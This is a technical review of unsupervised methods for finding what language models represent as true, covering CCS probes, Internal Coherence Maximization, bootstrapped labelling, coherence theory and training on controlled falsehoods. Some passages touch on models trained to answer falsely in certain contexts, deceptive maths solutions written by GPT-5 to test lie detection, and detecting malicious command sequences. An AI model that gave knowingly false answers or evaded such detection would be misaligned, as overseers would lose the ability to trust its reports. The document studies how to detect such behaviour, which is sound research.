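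Random directions can beat chance when researchers use labels to choose which end counts as true. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023), they averaged 63.9% accuracy across several models and datasets, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for the principal component. Without labels, random directions would average 50%, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely. Researchers usually use labels to make this choice for CCS too, so part of its lead over guessing comes from labels.

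Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B. They used five datasets on which CCS worked well, with average accuracies from 87% to 100%. The averages were 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, but 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. Preventing the probe from giving every text 0.5 did not restore accuracy.

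Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations barely vary, because both outputs stay close to 0.5 and add up to about one regardless of the texts' content. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, often including truth, because the contrast pairs were built to differ in truth. The logical rule that motivated CCS therefore contributes less than the choice of texts and the search for a prominent difference between them.

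### Why the loss cannot single out truth

Take any yes/no property of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two losses are then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

and

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

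*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the correct answer is yes, whether most people think it is yes, or whether the question has an odd number of letters. The loss links each statement to its negation but doesn't link one question to another, so each question can be answered either way. For 100 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers can reach zero loss.

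Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for probes that don't reach zero loss. For any question, replacing each output p with 1 − p reverses the probe's answer without changing the loss. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This proof uses a corrected confidence loss, since the original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

The two proofs show that when CCS finds truth, the loss alone can't explain why. Truth must also be easier to find in the activations than the other properties that would satisfy the loss. The proofs don't show that training will produce the probes they describe. A linear probe can use only what the activations encode along some direction, and the activations may not encode whether the number of letters is odd.

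### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other prominent features to the texts. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each was positive or negative. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text, choosing at random but using the same word for both halves of a pair. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The principal component also distinguished the two words.

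A probe can do this even though both halves of each pair contain the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts lie at 1.5 and −1.5 when they end in "Banana", but at 0.5 and −0.5 when they end in "Shed". Subtracting the average for "positive" texts, 1, and for "negative" texts, −1, puts the "Banana" pairs at 0.5 and −0.5, and the "Shed" pairs at −0.5 and 0.5. Every pair is now perfectly consistent, and the direction separates the two words.

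In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and added a sentence giving her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the probes did this less, but they still often predicted her opinion when the text repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might have detected only whether the word at the end of the text matched the word in Alice's sentence, rather than tracking her opinion.

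In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It gave examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except when the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately answered wrongly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. This result is less secure because the principal component stayed accurate, CCS stayed accurate on T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

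The last of these tests used questions that invite common misconceptions, without inserting a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues found that the probes were more accurate when the prompt told Chinchilla to take the questions literally and avoid myths. They argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the probes detect knowledge. However, Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true. The instructions may have made Chinchilla more likely to do so, in which case the probes could be detecting knowledge that the model doesn't always use.

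### Choosing which end means "true"

CCS sorts statements into two groups but, like any method that relies only on the negation rule, it can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires truth labels. A single label would not be enough to choose reliably, because if a probe is right 71% of the time, one randomly chosen label would lead to the wrong choice 29% of the time.

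They also describe a way to tell which group is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in one group and "Paris is in Italy" in the other. If the groups reflect truth, one statement is true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Italy" must be false, and the group containing it is the false one. As a check, "Paris is in France or Paris is in Italy" should be in the true group.

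We can use conjunctions to tell correct true/false labels from reversed ones, because reversing every label preserves the rule for negation but breaks the rule for "and". If one statement is true and another is false, their conjunction is false. Reversing all three labels makes the conjunction true even though one of its parts is labeled false.

This method works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements and the probe transfers to them. It also cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or someone's beliefs. If Alice believes that Paris is in Italy and not in France, she should also reject the conjunction. The method would then correctly identify the statements Alice rejects, and we might mistake them for the false ones.

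### Whether truth is one of a few candidates

Burns has replied to this kind of objection that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth. Researchers could then list them all and work out which one represents what the model itself takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues instead expect a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps it predict what they write. They also doubt that stronger consistency rules would solve the problem, because such rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but another person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

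Schouten and Bloem's version of CCS can list candidate truth directions. For each direction, it compares the variance of the summed activations of a statement and its negation with the variance of the individual activations. If the two activations lie on opposite sides of zero, they cancel out when added, so the sum varies much less. This comparison gives an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix problem with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. The solution ranks directions by how strongly statements and their negations contrast along them.

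This ranking helped explain a failure on COPA, a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest activations and found that this direction mostly separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. CCS was also less reliable on datasets where no single direction stood out.

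Schouten and Bloem needed labels to find out that the second direction was better. If there are only a few candidates, a few labels may be enough to choose between them, which would still be useful. But labels can't separate two candidates that agree on every question people can answer. For example, what a model represents as true and what it predicts a well-informed person would believe might differ only on harder questions, which are the ones for which Burns and colleagues wanted a method without labels.

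### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel out the difference between true and false but keep features that both halves share, such as an inserted word. They used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, then normalised each group separately. In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", the "positive" texts ending in "Banana" all lie at 1.5, so subtracting their own average moves them to 0. The other three kinds of text also move to 0, so the direction no longer separates the words.

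They tested this on Mistral 7B. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained with truth labels.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | Principal component | Principal component with clustering | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
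| Misconceptions, prompt with a careful professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The inserted words had lowered the accuracy of CCS relative to the probe trained with labels, and clustering recovered more than half of that loss. Laurito and colleagues normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the improved probes worked even with the distraction still present. They also found that opinions distracted CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

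Clustering didn't help with the prompts about misconceptions. These prompts contain no distracting feature that divides the texts into groups. They change accuracy by affecting how the model answers. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't address the difference between a model's own knowledge and that of a character it simulates.

### Changing the loss and balancing the questions

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one that rewards a large distance between the halves of each pair and penalises midpoints far from zero. A setting λ controls the balance between the two. If λ is 0, the midpoints don't matter and the method reduces to the principal component. With the best λ, average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. However, they used truth labels to choose λ, so this doesn't show that the same improvement is possible without labels.

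Fry and colleagues also warn against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. They trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA using the same questions. The probe with much more confident outputs was right only 52.3% of the time, while the other was right 97.8% of the time. Even so, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, says the output can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of truth. That interpretation needs a separate test of whether statements with an output of 0.9 are true about 90% of the time.

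Another hidden advantage of the original experiments was that their answers were balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS and similar methods can fail when most questions have the same answer. Normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose that, along the truth direction, true texts lie at +1 and false texts at −1. If half the answers are "yes", the "Yes" texts have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If 90% are "yes", the average is 0.8 and the variance is only 0.36. Normalisation subtracts the average, which leaves the true texts at 0.2. This makes truth less prominent, so the probe is more likely to learn something else. Researchers can't always balance a set of questions without already knowing many of the answers.

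### Whether the direction holds in new contexts

There is some good evidence that unsupervised probes can work even when a model's outputs are false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) studied models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Middle-layer probes, including unsupervised probes, generalised well from contexts where the models were truthful to contexts where they weren't. The models therefore kept a usable representation of the correct answer while giving a wrong answer.

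*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually did better than chance on questions asked without any earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions related to what had been discussed. A probe with a fixed direction can score below chance only if it tends to put true statements where it previously put false ones. CCS was also unreliable on general factual questions unrelated to the conversation, so checking a probe on such questions before a conversation starts doesn't ensure that it will keep working.

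## Labelling statements by how well they predict one another

CCS links each statement only to its negation, while Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also links different questions to one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use ICM to search for a set of true and false labels in which a model can predict each label from all the others, then fine-tune the model on those labels. They start from pretrained models, meaning models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They think such a model already represents concepts like mathematical correctness, so the labels only have to bring out the right one.

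### The score

ICM shows the model a prompt full of labelled statements, followed by one more statement, and reads off the probability of its label. For a set D of statements xᵢ with labels yᵢ, mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements).

If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as "true when the arithmetic is right", the model can infer the pattern from the other examples and assign each label a high probability. The other examples don't help it predict random labels.

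Labels that are all "true" are also easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues add simple rules. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. If I(D) counts the violations, the full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

ICM can also identify which group of statements is the true one, which CCS could not do from the negation rule. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The natural labelling marks the second and fourth true. The opposite labelling satisfies the rules equally well, but a pretrained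 model assigns it a lower probability because it has learned from text how people use the words "harmless" and "true".

### One relabelling step

Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of statements, so ICM builds up the labelled set gradually. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then picks one statement at a time to label or relabel.

Suppose the set so far contains "2 + 2 = 4" marked true, "5 + 1 = 9" marked false and "3 + 4 = 8" marked true. The last label is a mistake left over from the random start. The model assigns each label a probability given the other two, and these probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Their logarithms add up to −2.34, so the score is −117.

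ICM now picks "3 + 4 = 7", and the model predicts "true". This contradicts the label on "3 + 4 = 8", so ICM tries every consistent way to label those two statements. The table gives made-up probabilities for all four labels, in the order the statements appeared.

| "3 + 4 = 8" | "3 + 4 = 7" | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | −213 |
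| false | true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −21 |
| false | false | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | −94 |

The second row has the best score, and it beats the old score of −117, so ICM accepts it. This step adds a correct label and fixes an old mistake. If ICM had scored the new label before resolving the contradiction, it might have rejected the correct label and kept the wrong one.

When the best option lowers the score by Δ, ICM still accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T). T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search, as in simulated annealing. With Wen and colleagues' settings, ICM accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Accepting drops early helps the search escape a bad start.

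The score penalises contradictions only lightly. With α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, because the formula counts it once in each order. Lowering the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.86 has about the same effect. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them in a separate step.

### Results against human and ground-truth labels

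Wen and colleagues used three main datasets. The task in GSM8K-verification is to judge whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem is correct, and in TruthfulQA, whether an answer to a question that invites misconceptions is correct. In Alpaca, it is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, so the labels record human judgments rather than facts. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on labels from different sources, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two. The last column gives the accuracy of a CCS probe, with the best layer and direction chosen using truth labels.

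| Dataset | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1% (ground truth) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (ground truth) | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of ground-truth labels on the two factual datasets and beat human labels on Alpaca. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label came from a vote of four people, so part of ICM's lead on Alpaca may reflect noise in the human training labels.

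A fourth test asked which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right, while the model fine-tuned on ICM labels got 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. Wen and colleagues care most about tasks like this, which a model can do better than the people who would otherwise label them.

ICM fails when the target concept isn't salient, meaning that the model doesn't readily pick it out from the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Anthropic notes that the basic version also can't handle long inputs, because it needs to fit many labelled examples into one prompt.

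The TruthfulQA result should also be given less weight. According to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset came from the truth labels. It forced two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their truth labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host the national government, and the answers "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" all have the same truth label. The rule makes them all true or all false, so a confident label for Rome also determines the labels for the other two. Wen and colleagues checked for leaks by rerunning ICM on a copy of the data without labels, but this check would miss the problem if the copy kept the groups that the rule uses.

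### Coherent labels for opinions

ICM's mistakes are not random. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors placed at random, and models prompted with it did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining errors are false labels that the model treats as consistent with the rest, and searching for inconsistent labels would miss them.

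*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to tasks where the right answer is whatever a particular group would say. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, examples with ICM labels gave 71.7% accuracy and examples with the group's real answers gave 71.2%. On OpinionQA, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent again did worse.

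ICM's success at predicting opinions makes its success on maths weaker evidence that coherence tracks truth. The same score recovered correct arithmetic in one case and the views of people in Turkey or Jordan in another, depending on the task description and the model's training.

### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM apart to see which pieces matter. Their main alternative is bootstrapped few-shot labelling:

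1. The model labels a random batch of statements without seeing any examples.
2. Eight of those predictions, half true and half false, go into a prompt, and the model uses them to label a new batch.
3. The new predictions become the examples in a longer prompt, with up to 128 of them, for the final labels.

They measured how much each method closed the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many ground-truth labels. If those two prompts give 50% and 80% accuracy, a method that reaches 77% has closed 90% of the gap. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, so a large part of the benefit comes from showing the model what the task looks like. Bootstrapping with a consistency rule applied between rounds closed 83–100% of the gap.

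This shows that ICM's elaborate search adds little on these datasets. Mutual predictability may still be useful, since each round of bootstrapping also picks labels that the model finds likely given the earlier ones. ICM's search also takes a lot of computation, because the model must reconsider all the labels so far at every step. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 statements with ICM, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

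They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples, even though they had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires truth labels.

The close match with ground-truth labels may also depend on small training sets. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on ground truth gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. They argue that the model learns something new from a larger set of correct labels, which it can't do from labels drawn from the model itself.

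### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The model answers the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in context. In probability theory the total doesn't depend on the order of the questions, but in a real language model it does, so Qiu and colleagues treat order-independence as an approximation.

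Their example asks which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. There is a 30% chance of mayonnaise on both. Otherwise, the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5% chance. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries (35% against 30% in each case).

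This example also shows that the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Always answering "mayonnaise" is coherent and has the best chance of getting both answers right, but it gets only 30% of individual answers right on average, compared with 35% for answering "mustard" and "ketchup". Semantic loss led to the same trade-off, with more paths entirely correct but slightly fewer individual marks correct.

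ICM's mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, while joint likelihood conditions each answer only on the earlier ones. Mutual predictability therefore ignores how probable the set is as a whole. In the sauce example, each "mayonnaise" makes the other certain, so the pair would get a perfect score of zero even if only 1% of people used mayonnaise. Two false beliefs that 1% of people always hold together would also score zero, but their joint likelihood would be only log₂ 0.01, or −6.64. Joint likelihood thus protects better against coherent falsehoods, provided that they are rare.

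### Short descriptions and the optimality theorem

A message with probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. Negated coherence is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the answers with a code based on the model's probabilities. Mayonnaise for both answers takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximising coherence means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description. The same idea is relevant to what models learn when trained from scratch.

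Statisticians already use description length to stop a model from overfitting. Suppose we have truth labels for N questions and want answers to many more. Many sets of answers fit the N labels perfectly and disagree about everything else. Regularisation chooses among them by penalising complexity. Qiu and colleagues look for the set of answers that maximises

(share of the N labels matched) − √[(2ℓ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

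where ℓ is the description length and δ is the chance we allow that the resulting guarantee fails. (The paper prints a minus sign before the last logarithm, but the guarantee would then become tighter as we demanded more certainty, so a plus sign seems to be intended.) Since ℓ is just −χ, favouring coherent answers is the same as penalising long descriptions.

The code depends on a set of probabilities, called the prior, so we have to decide whose probabilities to use. In their optimality theorem, Qiu and colleagues show that the worst-case accuracy the method guarantees is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe the correct answers when the code is built from the prior instead of the true distribution.

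### The assumption that connects coherence to truth

The theorem shows which prior would be best, but not that a pretrained language model is that prior. Qiu and colleagues assume this when they take the pretrained model to be the best available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. The connection between coherence and truth depends entirely on that assumption, because nothing else in the definition of coherence refers to the world.

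Pretraining brings a model close to its training text, including the text's errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the set of answers in which a whale is a fish with gills, 0.3 to the set in which it is a mammal without gills, and 0.1 to everything else. The first set has a coherence of −0.74 and the second −1.74, so maximising coherence selects the first set, which is wrong. A prior that gave the correct set 0.9 would be 0.15 bits from the truth instead of 1.74, and it would lead to the right answers. The theorem correctly ranks that prior higher, but this doesn't help someone who has only the first model.

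Qiu and colleagues write that optimising plausibility across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". This is true if the model assigns the truth higher overall plausibility than any coherent falsehood. That condition may not hold for a popular misconception with many supporting claims in the training text.

The theorem also applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the answers take 100 bits to describe and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, the guarantee subtracts √(2,000/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of labelled questions. With 2,000 questions this term is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes 200,000 questions. ICM, however, uses no labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's earlier training can take the place of the labels,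 but they support this with a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

Their experiments are preliminary and, as they acknowledge, don't compare coherence with other kinds of regularisation. In one, they had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, along with deceptive solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But the deceptive solutions were less useful for predicting one another, so a measure based on coherence told the two kinds apart. This is a promising result for detecting lies that don't fit together. However, GPT-5 wasn't asked to build a shared set of false principles across the problems, so the test provides little evidence about coherent falsehoods.

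In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly picked some of 100 maths problems and had Llama 3.2 1B answer them again with answers to the other problems in the prompt. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking the best of 40 rounds overstates how well the method works. Early versions sometimes collapsed, and they suspect that the process can drift towards answers that are very coherent but often wrong. They made it more stable by generating half of the new answers with the model's original prompt.

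### Which model judges the coherence

If everything depends on the prior, the choice of model should matter a lot. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tests this with free-form answers. It measures how well a fixed judge model can predict another model's answer to one question from that model's answers to others. It then compares these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses.

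Larger pretrained judges gave scores that agreed better with the ratings, but among judges trained to follow instructions, larger models agreed less well. For judges trained to reason step by step, the effect of size fell in between. Qiu and colleagues report the same ordering in a test with Qwen3 judges and eight rated models.

The study attributes this to a difference in training: pretraining and reasoning training both optimize for truth, while instruction training optimizes for what people prefer. This fits the theory, since instruction training would move the prior away from the distribution of correct answers. But LMArena ratings also record people's preferences, so they are an odd measure of truth. The finding shows that a coherence score depends heavily on the judge, but not which judge is best at finding true answers.

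The study also trained models for consistency. This did not improve their accuracy on forecasting questions, and neither did any other method it tried for training a single aspect of truth-seeking. Training on the outcomes of forecasts, however, did make models more consistent. The study presents its findings as preliminary, but they are what we would expect if improving accuracy improves consistency more reliably than the reverse.

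### Tests with a more prominent feature than truth

The datasets in Wen and colleagues' main tests made labelling easier for unsupervised methods, because correctness was the most obvious thing to label, true and false examples were roughly balanced, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested bootstrapped few-shot labelling instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and its labels are about as accurate. They also tested CCS, principal components and several new combinations.

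The first tests added a distracting feature to GSM8K. Each prompt contained a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to choose the better one. In one version, the prompt also mentioned that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution instead had extra punctuation, and within 2 when one was in a different tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion reduced accuracy most because it is the most salient of the three features to the model.

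They saw the same problem with real political statements from LIAR, a fact-checking dataset. The statements had labels for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

### Unbalanced data

When misbehaviour is rare, few of the available examples will show it. Canavan and colleagues therefore used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the computer command sequences were safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that used the training set got an AUROC above 0.75.

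The exception was a probe trained not on these examples but on truth labels for very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, so training on labels from an easy task doesn't always carry over to a hard one.

Imbalance did less harm on GSM8K. CCS and principal components did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues expected normalisation to cause trouble in both cases, and they have no explanation for the first result.

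### Questions without a definite answer

The last challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

Canavan and colleagues measured this by relative confidence. They pooled equal numbers of mathematical and political scores and calculated the share of the total variance that came from differences among the mathematical scores. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of question alike, and 80% if the two kinds have the same average score but the political scores are spread half as widely.

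Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But every unsupervised method, and every method that used easy labelled examples, had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a relative confidence below 60% means the political scores vary at least four-fifths as widely as the mathematical ones.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated maths from politics, a consistent division that has nothing to do with truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026) reports that bootstrapped few-shot labelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Those labels are easy to predict from a few examples, so they would score highly on a measure like mutual predictability. A user who saw only the scores could not tell that the model had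 switched from labelling correct arithmetic to labelling liberal answers.

### Partial gains from ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random or the top principal components, and added them one by one, reversing any direction that disagreed with the group on most examples. On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose labels matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. These ensembles did not help in the same way on a dataset of online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content and the distracting feature was toxicity.

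The second was to add easy examples with truth labels. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. Another gave each direction in an ensemble more weight if it ranked the easy examples well. Both used the easy labels to rule out directions unrelated to truth. These combinations sometimes did better than either approach alone, but none worked reliably on all three challenges. For instance, on the mixture of maths and politics, an ensemble of principal components weighted by easy examples ranked the maths solutions poorly.

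The tests did not cover fine-tuning, which gave Wen and colleagues their main results, and Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing school maths with political opinions is not very realistic. Their more general warning also applies to ICM. They could see these failures only because they had truth labels for the test questions. Those labels don't exist for the tasks where people most want unsupervised methods, so a method that had found the wrong pattern could keep producing confident, coherent labels without anyone noticing.

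## Training models on controlled falsehoods

CCS and ICM start from a model that has already been trained, and nobody knows exactly what its training text contained. If the model prefers a true claim to a false one, the true claim may have been more common in that text or appeared in better-written documents. Researchers can rule out these explanations by writing the training text themselves. They then know how often each claim appears, whether the true and false versions share a format, and whether the false claims follow a rule.

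### Each problem solved twice

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency alone can't lead the model to favor either.

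| Solution | After expanding the bracket | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 11 |
| False rule, a(b + c) = ab + c | 6x + 5 − 4x | 2x + 5 |

In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contain random errors, which are incoherent falsehoods. In another, all the wrong solutions to each type of problem follow the same false rule. These falsehoods are coherent, because anyone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer.

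The design is based on description length. A short rule covers all the correct answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A single false rule is about as short as the correct one. If training favours short descriptions, a model should be more likely to give correct answers than random errors, but equally likely to follow the correct rule or the false one.

### Why pair accuracy misleads

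Studies of contradictory training data usually measure pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the true version a higher likelihood than one chosen false version. This measure is flawed when an error can take several forms.

Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers to each problem. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. Its pair accuracy is 100% because the correct answer is always more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

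Krestnikov instead calculates the aggregate share, which compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

The sum covers every false completion the error generator can produce. For the model that copies frequencies, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. The number of possible errors makes no difference, because N equally likely errors get 0.5/N each and still add up to 0.5. The share is also 0.5 if the model has memorized which error went with each problem, since that error gets 0.5 and the others get 0. The baseline is therefore 50% for a model that matches frequencies without favoring true completions. If each problem has one correct solution and K wrong ones, the baseline is 1/(K + 1).

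A program generates the errors, so every possible one can be listed. Each problem in the main test has between 4 and 35 possible errors, with an average of 12. Adding another error to the sum can only lower the share, so a result above the baseline is hard to dismiss. A result below the baseline is harder to interpret, because a weak model may spread probability over many wrong answers when it can't do the calculation.

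### Random errors and a single false rule

The main experiment used four model sizes, with four training runs for each. The third column compares the correct solution only with the wrong one that appeared in training.

| Parameters | Random errors: aggregate share | Random errors: share against one error | Random errors: pair accuracy | False rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
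| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model has a modest preference for correct answers over random errors. Its aggregate share is 9 points above the baseline, while its pair accuracy is 37 points above 50%. Pair accuracy therefore makes the preference look about four times as large as it is. For the smaller models, pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for truth even though the aggregate share shows none.

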